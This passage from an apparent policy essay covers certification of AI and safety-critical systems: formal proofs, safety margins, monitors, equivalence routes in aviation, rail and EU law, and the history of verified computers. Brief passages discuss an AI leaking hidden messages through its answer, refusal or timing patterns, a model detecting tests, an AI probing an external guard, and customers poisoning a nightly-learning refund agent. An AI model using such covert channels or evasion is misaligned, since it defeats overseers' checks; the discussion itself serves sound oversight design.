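The specifications in the top four rows concern quantities or records that a machine can check, but the harm in the last two depends on what happens in somebody's mind. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* suggests borrowing from the law here too. Helping someone carry out a biological attack is already a crime, so an AI system could be forbidden to do it and made to refuse whenever it was unsure. This is a sensible policy for a chatbot, but a court decides what counts as help after the event, when it has the facts, while a verifier would need a mathematical definition in advance.

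Ammann proposes a way to limit manipulation without defining it. An AI system would have to prove that its answer to a problem is the only correct one. It could then only give that answer or decline, so it could not hide a message in its choice of answer. Each reply would carry at most one bit of information beyond the answer. Over 1,000 questions, however, the pattern of answers and refusals could carry 1,000 bits, enough for about 200 letters of text. The system might also send signals through how long it takes to reply. And most of what people want from a chatbot, such as a letter or a piece of advice, has no single correct answer.

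Ammann thinks her approach suits fields that scientists understand well and that don't depend on what particular individuals do, such as power grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots. A sceptic commenting on her essay complained that advocates cite narrow, well-understood systems to argue that guarantees are feasible, but dangerous general AI to argue that they are necessary. This criticism is fair, because a proof about braking is hardly evidence that anyone could prove something similar about loss of control over AI. Ammann's better argument is that provably secure software and infrastructure would limit the damage from any attacker, human or AI.

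### Margins, monitors and a duty to stop

Where engineers can specify the harm precisely, they can do a good deal to guard against false assumptions. The simplest method is to assume the worst case and leave more room. The table applies the formula to 5-metre cars travelling at 20 metres per second, each keeping exactly the safe gap.

| What the certificate allows for | Safe gap | Cars per lane per hour |
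|---|---|---|
| The original assumptions | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| A wet road, on which the follower brakes at 3 m/s² | 76.7 m | 880 |
| A leader that stops dead | 81.5 m | 830 |
| Both of these | 101.7 m | 675 |
| Ice, on which the follower brakes at 1.5 m/s² | 157.3 m | 440 |

A certificate that required cars to allow for ice all year would cut road capacity by more than 60 per cent. Koopman and colleagues calculated that cars travelling at 25 metres per second need a gap of about 40 metres when both have good grip, but 727 metres when the rear car is on ice and the front car has excellent grip. Few people would accept the larger gap on a summer's day, so a company whose cars kept it would struggle to attract customers.

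They propose dividing conditions into many small sets, such as flat dry roads and icy hills, each with its own proof and its own gap. The car chooses a set using the weather, the map and occasional tests of its brakes. It might switch to the icy set before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it has detected no ice. The proofs hold within each set, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has chosen the right one.

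The car therefore has to monitor the assumptions as well as the gap. The design in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) hands control to a backup when the gap becomes unsafe. On the wet road, this wouldn't help if the computer still assumed braking of 4 metres per second squared, because it would treat a gap of 60 metres as safe. *Slow Down, Move Over* uses the formal model to derive monitors that measure whether simulated cars behave as modelled. A similar monitor on a real car could detect that the brakes were getting less grip than the proof assumed.

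If the monitor gave a warning while the leader was still cruising, the follower could slow from 20 to about 17.4 metres per second, and 56.5 metres would be enough again. If the leader braked first, the warning would come too late. A monitor needs time to work, so the certificate should include enough margin to cover it.

The sceptic who commented under Ammann's essay also objected that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That is a good reason to avoid the word "guarantee", but engineers can use the proof to decide what to monitor. The proof about the two cars depends on a short list of numbers, most of which an engineer can find a way to check, whereas good test results don't come with such a list.

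Monitoring also limits what the certificate can guarantee. Suppose the brakes are worse than the proof assumes on one trip in 1,000, and the monitor misses one such case in 100. The proof then fails to cover one trip in 100,000. Most of those trips will still end safely because nobody brakes hard in front of the car. Engineers can only measure all these rates, not prove them. Using a proof to meet Russell's target of a one-in-100-million chance per year of losing control would require similar measurements for the assumptions about the AI system's surroundings. Those would probably be harder to get than the proof.

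An authority could list the proof's assumptions in the certificate, require a monitor for each, and oblige the operator to stop the system or switch to a backup as soon as an assumption failed. The operator would also have to report the failure so that the authority could correct the certificates of similar systems. With those conditions, a proof about a car's following distance or a grid's voltage would be a reasonable basis for certification, even though the model will sometimes be wrong.

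The duty to stop is useful only if there is a safe way to stop and enough time to do it. A car can usually pull over, though stopping in the middle of a motorway is dangerous. A power grid needs a backup controller. No instrument would detect that a chatbot's user had begun to plan an attack, and nobody can take back an answer after the user has seen it.

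## How a design outside the standard could be admitted

An authority that approves designs in advance will eventually receive an application for a system that matches none of them. That system may be dangerous, or safer than any approved design. Regulators of aircraft, railways and buildings have dealt with such applications for decades. In the United States, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has one route for aircraft that break a rule and another for aircraft that no rule covers.

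| Route | Who applies | What they must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent level of safety (US aviation) | The manufacturer | Other features make up for breaking a rule | The FAA |
| Special conditions (US aviation) | The manufacturer | The design meets a rule that the FAA wrote for it | The FAA |
| Common safety method (European rail) | The company making the change | Every risk is acceptable by one of three methods | The company, after an independent assessment, and a national authority if the change needs authorisation |
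| Alternative materials and methods (US building codes) | The owner or builder | The alternative is at least as good as what the code prescribes | The local building official |

### Aircraft that the rules did not foresee

The FAA can certify an aircraft that does not comply with a provision if compensating factors provide an equivalent level of safety, according to the eCFR. Suppose a rule requires a warning light in the cockpit and a manufacturer prefers a spoken warning. The manufacturer would have to show that pilots notice the voice at least as reliably as they would the light.

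A regulator can admit a design outside the standard only if the law provides for it. In 2001, the FAA ordered manufacturers to look for faults that could ignite the vapour in fuel tanks, but the order had no provision for equivalent designs. The FAA had to add one in a second rule, *Equivalent Safety Provisions for Fuel Tank System Fault Tolerance Evaluations (SFAR 88)* (2002). An AI law could include such a provision from the start.

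If an aircraft has a novel feature that the rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *What is a special condition?* explains that these are regulations for one particular design. They must make that design as safe as the existing rules make other aircraft.

In 2007, the FAA issued special conditions for the large lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787, because its existing rules covered older kinds of battery. One condition was that the design had to prevent a battery from heating up uncontrollably. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries did so within two weeks, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two such failures in that time would have been at most about 1 in 20,000. The FAA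 grounded the aircraft until Boeing had redesigned the installation. US accident investigators later criticised Boeing for assuming that a short circuit in one cell would not spread to the others, and the FAA for not noticing the problem. The special conditions addressed the right hazard, but the evidence that the battery met them was poor.

The FAA can ask a new design for an equivalent level of safety because it knows roughly what that level is from decades of rules and accident records. An AI authority would have no level to compare a new design against until it had approved at least one design or set a limit on some harm.

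### Three methods on European railways

Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, a company that changes part of a railway first decides whether the change is significant for safety. It considers the worst credible failure, how new and complex the change is, and whether anyone could monitor or reverse it. It must also take recent small changes into account, so it cannot avoid scrutiny by splitting a large change into small ones. A similar rule would be useful for AI models that developers update every few weeks.

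If the change is significant, the company lists the hazards and shows that each one is acceptable by at least one of three methods:

1. **Codes of practice.** The company follows widely recognised rules that control the hazard, and does not have to analyse it further.
2. **A reference system.** The company compares the new system with a similar one that has already proved acceptably safe in use and would still win approval today. The two must have similar functions, operating conditions and surroundings.
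3. **Explicit risk estimation.** The company estimates the risk and compares it with a set criterion. In the 2013 text, a technical failure that could directly cause a catastrophe needed no further reduction if it happened at most once in a billion operating hours. A 2015 amendment kept that figure for accidents that could kill many people and allowed one in 10 million hours for accidents that would affect very few.

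A company building a new train could follow a code for the brakes, copy the doors from a train that has run safely for years, and need to estimate the risk only of the hydrogen tank. If the doors differed from the older train's, the company would have to show that they were at least as safe.

An independent assessor checks the work but cannot dictate which method the company uses. The company decides how to respond to the assessor's report, records any disagreement and declares in writing that the risks are under control. If the change needs authorisation, the national authority can demand more checks only if it demonstrates a substantial safety risk. This keeps railways from waiting on officials, but it would suit advanced AI badly because the authority carries the burden of proof at the last step, while Russell wants the provider to carry it.

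A failure on the Cambrian line in Wales shows why a reference system must already be proven in use. The line got a new signalling system in 2011, before the 2013 regulation. In October 2017, the system restarted and stopped sending temporary speed limits to trains, while the signallers' screen still showed the limits as active. One train approached a level crossing at about 80 kilometres an hour where the limit was 30, but nobody was hurt. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that the system's safety justification relied on documents from another project that was still in development. Such a project would not qualify as a reference system under the 2013 regulation.

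### A timber tower in Milwaukee

The International Building Code, on which most American building codes are based, lets a local official accept a material or method that the code does not mention. The official must find that it satisfies the intent of the code and is at least equivalent to what the code prescribes in qualities such as strength, fire resistance and durability. The official can require tests, which the applicant pays for.

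The developers of Ascent, a 25-storey tower in Milwaukee that opened in 2022, wanted to build the upper 19 storeys of timber, far more than the local code allowed. Thick timber chars on the outside, and the charred layer protects the wood beneath. Columns in a building that tall must withstand fire for three hours, and Ascent's did so in a furnace test at a federal laboratory. The 2021 edition of the model code allows timber buildings of up to 18 storeys, so many later builders will not need an exception.

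The comparison was fairly simple because the code measures fire resistance in hours, whatever the material. Some AI harms also have a common scale, such as the money an agent can lose in a day. Manipulation has none, so an official could not say whether a new chatbot was as safe as an approved one in that respect.

### Standards and alternatives in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes under Article 40 that a system conforming to the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

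A provider may ignore the standards and show in some other way that its system complies. If the standards bodies do not produce adequate standards, Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications. Systems that follow these are also presumed to comply, and a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent to them. This is much like the FAA's rule, except that the act does not specify what evidence would be enough.

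So far, there are few standards for a design to depart from. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Amendments in July 2026 therefore postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

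The first harmonised standard, EN 18286:2026 on quality management, appeared in October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Like ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns how a company organises its work, not the design of its products. The other standards were still in development, including one on human oversight, the part of the act closest to controllability. Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024), in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, ask how much of that subject lawmakers should leave to standards. Private bodies write standards by consensus and usually sell them, whereas laws are made democratically and are free to read.

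Manufacturers that depart from the standards may also need an outside assessment that others can avoid. Some product laws let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it has followed harmonised standards. For a high-risk AI product, the amended act allows this only if the manufacturer has also followed standards or common specifications covering all the act's technical requirements (official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

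The amendments also let the Commission limit one of the act's requirements for a type of product if the law on that product already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies.

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules that have applied since August 2025. The Commission has not yet asked for harmonised standards for them and instead refers providers to a voluntary code of practice. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* (2025) reports that the Commission issued an opinion in August 2025 that the code meets the act's requirements. A provider that does not follow the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", according to the law firm AKD's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Following the code does not give a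 provider a presumption of conformity, because only harmonised standards do that.

"Adequate" may be easier to satisfy than "equivalent", since a provider does not have to match the code measure by measure. But it is vaguer, so a provider with an unusual way of controlling its model cannot know in advance what the regulator will accept.

### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose an approved design fails dangerously once in a million hours, and an applicant wants to show by testing alone that a new design is no worse. If failures come at a constant rate *λ*, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*λn*). The highest rate that still has a 5 per cent chance of producing a clean record is

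*λ* = ln(20)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* hours without a failure, the tester can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n* per hour. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes about 3 million hours of testing, which is 342 years for one system or about four months for 1,000 copies. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

The test is also unfair to designs that really are equivalent.

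| True failure rate of the new design | Chance of 3 million hours without a failure |
|---|---|
| The same as the approved design's | 5% |
| Half | 22% |
| A tenth | 74% |
| A thirtieth | 90% |

A design exactly as safe as the approved one would fail this test 19 times in 20, so an applicant would need a much safer design to have a good chance of passing. The authority could require only 50 per cent confidence, which would cut the test to about 700,000 hours and give an equally safe design an even chance of passing. But a design twice as dangerous as the approved one would then pass one time in four.

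These figures do not hold if the model detects the test or its developer retrains it during testing. Testing alone can therefore realistically show equivalence only when the approved design fails fairly often and its failures do little harm.

### How a guard shortens the test

An applicant can do much better if harm occurs only when two things go wrong. Suppose the AI attempts a dangerous action once every 1,000 hours, and a guard outside it blocks all but one in 1,000 of these attempts. The whole system will then fail only once in a million hours.

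| Attempts that the guard misses | Attempts the AI may make | Test hours without an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| All (no guard) | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 |

The applicant still has to establish how often the guard fails. A formal proof can rule out errors in the guard's logic, and if the guard is identical to the one in the approved design, the applicant can reuse the existing evidence that the logic is correct. Engineers then have to test the hardware and the installation. They can send the guard 3,000 forbidden requests in an afternoon, and if it blocks them all, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. If they also have a limit for the AI at 95 per cent confidence, they can be at least 90 per cent confident that both limits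 are correct.

As with a car's two camera systems, multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. The failures probably are independent if the guard is a program that counts payments, but not if the guard is a second language model or the AI searches for the guard's weaknesses.

Comparing parts can also make testing harder. Suppose the approved design fails once per million hours, and nine-tenths of its failures come from parts that the new design keeps. The part being replaced then causes only one failure per 10 million hours. To show by testing alone that the new part is no worse, the applicant would need 30 million failure-free hours.

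### A refund agent that keeps learning

Suppose an authority has approved a design for refund agents like the one in the earlier example, with a fixed language model that can pay customers only through a small payment program. A company now applies to certify an agent whose model learns every night from that day's conversations. The authority could take six steps:

1. It lists everything that the approved design does to keep people safe.
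2. The applicant explains how the new design does each of these things.
3. The applicant and independent reviewers list the hazards that the approved design did not have.
4. The authority decides what evidence it needs for each item before anyone runs a test, so that the applicant cannot pick the tests it happened to pass.
5. If the evidence is good enough, the authority allows limited use until a fixed date.
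6. It reviews the results, extends or withdraws the permission, and publishes its reasons.

The first, second and fourth steps might produce a table like this:

| Safety function | Approved design | New design | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the day's losses | Payment program with proven limits | The same program | A check that the files are identical and that the agent has no other way to pay |
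| Stop on request | The operating system ends the agent's processes | It must also end the nightly training | A proof covering both, followed by drills |
| Resist dishonest customers | The model passed a set of tests | The model changes every night | The same tests, plus new ones, on every version before use |
| Show investigators what happened | A log of conversations | The log and a saved copy of every version | A successful attempt to reproduce an old decision |

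The third step would reveal that a group of customers could, over several weeks, teach the model to grant refunds for a certain false excuse, which would then work for everybody. The approved agent lacks this hazard because nothing a customer tells it affects later customers. The applicant might respond by having staff review the training data or by restoring an earlier version of the model when refunds rise.

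In the fifth step, the authority has to balance caution against speed. If the approved agent makes one wrongful refund in 1,000, the new agent must make about 3,000 correct refunds in a row, each checked by a person, before the authority can be 95 per cent confident that it is no worse. That takes 300 days at 10 refunds a day and a month at 100 a day, but the faster rate raises the possible daily loss from £500 to £5,000.

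Nightly learning also undermines the evidence from the trial, because the model changes between the first refund and the last. The authority could accept the limit on losses at once, since that limit does not depend on the model. But it would have no good reason to think that next month's model will resist dishonest customers as well as today's. It could require the company to stop the learning after the trial, or allow the learning to continue with a much lower daily limit.

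Aviation extends permission gradually in a similar way. A twin-engine airliner on an ocean route may be hours from the nearest airport, so the FAA sets stricter limits on engine shutdowns for aircraft approved to fly farther from one. According to the eCFR, the limit is 5 shutdowns per 100,000 engine-hours for aircraft approved to fly up to two hours from an airport, and 1 per 100,000 for those approved to go beyond three. Manufacturers that win approval early must also track and resolve problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours.

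By 2 August 2027, each EU member state must have a regulatory sandbox, in which a company can test an innovative AI system for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities. The plan may include real-world trials. Testing in a sandbox could provide the evidence for an equivalence finding, though the AI Act's alternative routes do not require a company to use one.

### Comparisons that are too easy

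An authority might match every listed function and still miss an unlisted one. Suppose the approved refund agent takes all day to issue 200 refunds, so staff usually notice when something is wrong. A faster agent with the same payment program could lose the full £10,000 in a minute. The old agent's slowness protected the shop, but its designers never described it as a safety feature. The authority should therefore examine how the approved design has avoided accidents in practice, as well as the safety features listed in its documents.

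Small losses of safety can also accumulate. If each new design is 5 per cent more dangerous than the last, no realistic test will detect the difference. After 20 designs, each compared only with the one before, the risk will be about 2.7 times the original.

American regulation of medical devices shows the risk of admitting a design because it resembles an earlier one. A manufacturer can sell many devices after showing that they are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which may itself have been admitted by comparison with an older one. DePuy's ASR XL hip implant reached the market through a chain of such comparisons going back decades. The company recalled it in 2010 after many patients had needed further surgery.

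The rail regulation offers some protection, because a reference system must still qualify for approval today. An AI authority could go further and compare every new design with the original one, or with a fixed limit on harm. It should also withdraw a reference design as soon as somebody finds a serious flaw in it, and re-examine every system it had admitted by comparison with that design.

### A route that nobody can afford

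The opposite danger is that the alternative costs so much that the standard becomes compulsory in practice. Suppose it costs £200,000 to certify a conventional design and £2 million to show that an unusual one is equivalent. A company will choose the unusual design only if it expects to gain at least £1.8 million more from it. A small company might therefore abandon a safer design, and the lock-in that critics of approved designs fear would follow even though the law allowed alternatives.

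The EU's rules create some pressure of this kind. A provider that rejects the code of practice for general-purpose models may face more scrutiny, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (*EU releases final code of practice for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Some extra scrutiny is reasonable, since the regulator has not seen the provider's methods before. But it makes who writes the standards more important, because few companies will want to depart from them. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission had already proposed speeding up European standard-setting and giving smaller companies more say, EUbusiness reported in October (*EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness*, 2026).

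An authority can reduce the cost by reusing its own work. The FAA's *List of Part 25 Rules with ARAC Recommendations* identifies airliner rules for which a manufacturer seeking an equivalence finding may cite an advisory committee's recommendations instead of building the whole argument itself. An AI authority could publish each finding, leaving out trade secrets, and let later applicants rely on it. The first applicant would still pay most of the cost, so the authority might waive that applicant's fees or make later applicants contribute.

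The amount of evidence should also depend on the possible harm. In US law, an applicant for a licence to run a rocket launch site who wants to depart from a rule must demonstrate "clearly and convincingly" that the alternative is as safe, according to the eCFR. That requirement is sensible for an AI system that could escape human control, but excessive for a refund agent that can lose at most £500 a day. The authority could also count how many applicants use the alternative route. If none did for several years, the route would probably be too expensive, and if most did, the standard would probably be out of date.

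## What happened when regulators and buyers asked for proofs

By that test, the US government's first requirement for formal proof was too expensive. In 1983 the Department of Defense published the Orange Book, its criteria for secure computers. A product in the highest class, A1, needed a formally verified design. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) lists 76 evaluations completed between 1984 and 1998, only four of them in class A1. The Paris metro also asked for proofs, and had a much better experience.

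### What class A1 required

The military wanted computers that could hold both secret and unclassified files without leaking the secret ones. A product in the B classes had to enforce labels on files, so that a program reading secret data could not write to a file that people without clearance could open. For A1, the maker also had to write a mathematical model of that policy and a formal specification of the system, and use an approved tool to show that the specification was consistent with the model.

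The Orange Book did not require developers to prove that their code matched the specification. Drafts included a higher class, A2, that would have required this, but the Department of Defense left it out of the final version. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) reports that specialists on one early project verified between 2 and 6 lines of code per working day. At 4 lines a day, one person would need about 50 years to verify a kernel of 50,000 lines, and there were probably fewer than 200 such specialists.

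Robert Boyer and J Moore, who built theorem provers, called this kind of certification a "travesty of mathematical proof". Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, thought it sensible. He argued that a proof about code is irrelevant if the specification is wrong, and that finding flaws in designs would bring the quickest benefit.

The model of security could be wrong too. In 1985 John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory described an imaginary computer, System Z, that answers any request by lowering every file and user to the lowest classification. He claimed that it satisfied the main theorem of the standard model, even though it protects nothing. Specialists disagreed about whether this refuted the model, but System Z raises the same worry as the sorting program that returns an empty list.

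### Who paid for A1

*Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System* (Smith, 2001) lists three products that completed A1 evaluations: Honeywell's SCOMP, Gemini's GEMSOS and a Boeing network. MacKenzie and Pottinger add Blacker, a set of devices for securing a defence network, which got its rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 SCOMPs and never broke even on them. It dropped the formal work when planning a new version, because its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 per cent compared with the class below.

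The best cost records come from LOCK, a government-funded system that was designed to meet A1 and cost about $23 million between 1987 and 1992. Formal specification and proof took 37,581 hours and added 58 per cent to the cost of the security-critical software. In 1967, an official of the National Security Agency (NSA) had guessed that a properly designed security monitor would cost at most about 10 per cent more than a minimal one.

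Smith reports that the formal work uncovered 68 per cent of the security flaws detected in LOCK's critical mechanisms. But when the company turned LOCK into a product for passing email between networks of different classifications, only 14 per cent of all the flaws detected were of a type that formal work could find. Smith concludes that the method is practical only if the formal model covers most of what matters about the system.

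Digital Equipment Corporation, then a leading computer maker, came close to completing an A1 product. It conceived a secure kernel for its VAX computers in 1981, had a prototype running by 1984 and began full testing with outside users in late 1989. The team was confident of an A1 rating, although it never finished the formal specification. Digital cancelled the project in 1990 because it expected too few sales. By then the kernel ran on ageing hardware and did not support Ethernet networks, and customers were replacing shared machines with workstations. Export controls would probably have blocked many sales, even to NATO allies.

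Steven Lipner wrote the history of the Orange Book and was also the manager who cancelled the kernel, so he isn't a neutral witness. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers, but the wider record supports his view that there weren't. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which evaluation took years, products reached the market expensive and out of date, and buyers chose cheaper rivals, which kept the price of secure products high. Government agencies asked for strong security in their invitations to bid, then waived or weakened the requirement.

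This is weaker evidence against a legal requirement than it looks, because unproven rivals stayed on sale throughout and a law could take them off the market. A law would not have shortened the eight years Digital needed to get from an idea to outside testing, but AI that writes proofs might shorten such delays now.

### From proof to protection profiles

By the late 1980s the government had adopted a lower goal, with the slogan "C2 by '92". The C2 class required password checks, audit records and file permissions, but no proofs. This goal had more success because makers were willing to submit their ordinary operating systems for evaluation.

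In the late 1990s an international scheme, the Common Criteria, replaced the Orange Book. It grades the depth of an evaluation from EAL1 to EAL7. According to *Verification and seL4* (Heiser, 2021), EAL7 requires formal methods down to the design but only informal evidence about the implementation. EAL7 therefore has the same gap between design and code as A1 did.

Of the 1,794 certified products counted in Common Criteria's *Certified Products List*, with figures running into 2025, five are at EAL7 or slightly above. One product at this level is Arbit Cyber Defence Systems' data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction. Its simple purpose probably made it easier to certify.

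A further 168 products are at EAL6 or slightly above, where the maker must state the security policy formally but can describe the design less strictly. France, Germany and the Netherlands certified all 173 products at these two levels. Formal methods are therefore still used in European certification, mostly in a weaker form than full proof.

In the United States, by contrast, the NSA withdrew its demanding requirements for separation kernels in 2011. Separation kernels are small operating systems that divide a computer into isolated compartments. One product had been certified against the requirements in 2008. The NSA cited difficulties with "assurance maintenance, scalability, cost and complexity" on complex commodity computers. Assurance maintenance means keeping a certificate valid as the product changes. seL4 and Amazon faced the same problem when changes broke their proofs.

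The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US scheme, has switched to protection profiles, according to NIST's glossary entry *Evaluation Assurance Level*. Each profile lists the security features required of a type of product, such as a firewall or a mobile phone, and the tests that a laboratory must run on those features. None of the 186 American products on the list has an assurance level. Since June 2013, government policy has required commercial security products for national security systems to comply with NIAP's programme.

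NIAP's reasons were mostly practical. In *Evaluating Commercial IT Products for National Security Systems* (2023), NIAP promises makers a faster, cheaper and more predictable process, and a wider market because 31 countries recognise the certificates. According to Lipner, NIAP also said in 2014 that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

Lipner adds that evaluated products had fared no better under attack than others. That is a serious criticism of evaluations that took years of paperwork, but nearly all those products were in classes without proofs, so we can infer very little from them about how an A1 system would have fared. The government gave up on proof because too few people would make or buy products with proofs, not because attackers had broken them.

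Profiles also have drawbacks. The template in Common Criteria's *Protection Profile for QQQQ* requires a product to claim "exact conformance", which means the maker may not add its own requirements to the evaluation. A company that proved its kernel correct would get the same certificate as a rival that had only passed the tests. An AI authority that adopted this rule would remove much of the reason to attempt a proof.

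A profile can also fail to cover a product's main purpose. According to atsec, a testing laboratory, NIAP revised its policy in February 2025 to require that a profile cover the primary purpose for which a product is marketed. Without such a rule, a company could get a chatbot's login page and encryption certified and then advertise the chatbot as certified.

### VIPER and the word "proved"

In Britain, people argued over whether a proof existed at all. Researchers at the Ministry of Defence designed a simple microprocessor, VIPER, for systems whose failure could kill people. At the end of 1986, they reported that they had mathematically proved that the detailed design met the specification. They made clear in the paper that part of the proof was unfinished, but the technical press announced that VIPER was mathematically free of design faults.

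The proof was supposed to connect four descriptions of the chip, from what each instruction should do down to the individual logic gates. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie explains how much of the proof had been completed.

| Link | Evidence by 1989 |
|---|---|
| From the specification to the main steps of each instruction | A computer-checked proof of more than a million steps |
| From the specification to a diagram of the chip's components | A partial proof of more than 7 million steps |
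| From the diagram to the logic gates | Simulation and checks of individual cases |
| From the logic gates to the physical chip | No proof is possible, so two firms made prototypes by different processes |

Avra Cohn, who did the computer-checked work at Cambridge, warned in May 1988 that calling the VIPER chip verified could mislead people. NASA then commissioned a review from two American specialists, Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt. Their *Report on the formal specification and partial verification of the VIPER microprocessor* concluded that the verification "was never completed". The former leader of the VIPER team wrote "agreed" repeatedly in the margins of a draft.

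By then companies had built businesses on the claim. Teknis, an Australian firm using VIPER to control railway crossings, threatened legal action in July 1990, according to a *Computer Weekly* article reproduced in Windley (1990), *VIPER info from COMP.RISKS*. The ministry replied that it was "a matter of interpretation of the words" and that no VIPER chip was known to have failed. Charter Technologies, a small English company that had licensed the technology, sued the ministry in January 1991 on grounds including misrepresentation. Charter went into liquidation before the case reached court, so no judge ruled on what counts as a proof.

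The chip would probably have sold badly anyway. MacKenzie says it was too slow and simple for many uses, and customers preferred processors whose faults they already knew. But a claim such as "proved from the specification to the main steps of each instruction" would not have been misleading. A certificate for an AI system should likewise name the two descriptions that a proof connects, list the links that rest on tests, and state whether a computer checked the proof.

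In its 1991 standard for safety-critical software, the ministry distinguished a formal proof from a "rigorous argument" of the kind mathematicians publish. It preferred formal proofs but allowed exceptions. In 2004, the ministry replaced those rules with a standard based on safety cases and left suppliers to decide whether a proof was the best evidence.

### The driverless trains of Paris

Line 14 of the Paris metro opened in October 1998 with no drivers, so software had to keep the trains apart and stop them if something went wrong. The operator, RATP, already had experience with formal methods from a train-control system it introduced in 1989. The supplier, Matra Transport, wrote the safety-critical software with the B method, in which developers start from a mathematical statement of what the program must do and work towards code in small steps, proving each step correct.

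Suppose a program lets trains into sections of track. The first description has two sets, occupied sections and sections a waiting train may enter, and a rule that no section is ever in both. An operation adds a section to the second set only if the section is unoccupied. The B tools turn this into a statement to prove, namely that if the rule holds before the operation, it holds afterwards. If the programmer forgets the condition, the statement is false and cannot be proved.

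The next description replaces the sets with rows of ones and zeros in memory, and the developer has to prove that the rows always match the sets. After enough such steps, the description is close enough to a program for a translator to convert it into ordinary code. The proof therefore covers much more than the design proof of an A1 system, but it still depends on the translator, the computer and the train sensors working correctly.

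Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the method, later published figures for line 14 and for a driverless shuttle at Charles de Gaulle airport that used the same method.

| | Line 14 | Airport shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of B | 115,000 | 183,000 |
| Lines of code produced, in the language Ada | 86,000 | 158,000 |
| Statements to prove | 27,800 | 43,610 |
| Share that needed a person's help | 8.1% | 3.3% |
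| Work on those proofs | 7.1 person-months | 4.6 person-months |

The second project required more proofs but less human help, so the initial effort proved worthwhile when the method was reused. The last row excludes the larger job of writing the descriptions in B and should not be compared with the 22 person-years that seL4 took.

Matra skipped the usual unit tests on the proved software. ClearSy, which sells the B tools, reported in 2007 that nobody had found a fault in that software since the proofs were finished, in later testing or in nearly nine years of service, and that it was still version 1.0. ClearSy has an interest in saying so, but a fault that stopped driverless trains in central Paris would have been hard to hide.

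Other suppliers had their own ways of writing software, so RATP did not insist on B for every later line. It developed a method called PERF, which translates a supplier's finished code into a mathematical model and proves safety properties of the model. RATP moved from a prescriptive rule, which accepts one way of building software, to a performance-based rule, which checks the result. PERF requires the supplier to hand over its code and RATP to have staff who can say what should be proved about it.

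### Proofs in place of tests in aircraft

Aviation authorities let companies choose whether to use formal proofs. The main guidance for aircraft software, DO-178C, lists objectives that the developer must meet, mostly by reviews and tests. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, explains how formal proofs can meet some of them. For example, a proof that a function always keeps a rudder command within 20 degrees either way could replace tests of values around those limits.

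The developer must show that the method is sound, meaning it never reports a property as true when it may be false. The leading verifiers for neural networks might not meet this requirement, since several have produced false proofs. If the proof is about source code, the developer must also show that the compiler preserves the property. Some tests on the real hardware are still required.

Engineers record which parts of the code run during testing, and a part that never runs may be a leftover or a hidden function. A proof doesn't run the code, so it produces no such record. DO-333 therefore calls for other checks, including that the requirements are complete and that the code contains no unintended data flows.

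Before DO-333 existed, Airbus had replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs for the A380. The proofs were worth paying for because they saved the company work. The makers of A1 systems had to do proofs in addition to everything else, and their customers would not pay for the proofs. An AI authority could follow the aviation example by requiring fewer tests from developers who supply a proof.

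### Neural networks in aircraft

The closest thing to a trial of formal proofs for learned systems is ForMuLA, a project of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the aerospace company Collins, which reported in 2023. Its neural network uses measurements of a bearing's condition to estimate how much longer the bearing will last. The researchers looked at whether tools could prove that sensor noise changes the estimate only slightly, and that the estimate does not rise when signs of damage increase.

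Both properties are precise and would matter to a mechanic, but proving them doesn't show that the estimate is right. A network that always output "500 hours" would have both properties, so the developer would still need data from real bearings. The project showed where formal methods could fit into certification, but the network was a research example, not a certified product.

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning treats formal methods as one way to show that a model is stable but does not require them. It covers models that stay fixed after approval, in systems that assist people or work with them under their supervision. In November 2025 the agency proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation and took comments until February 2026.

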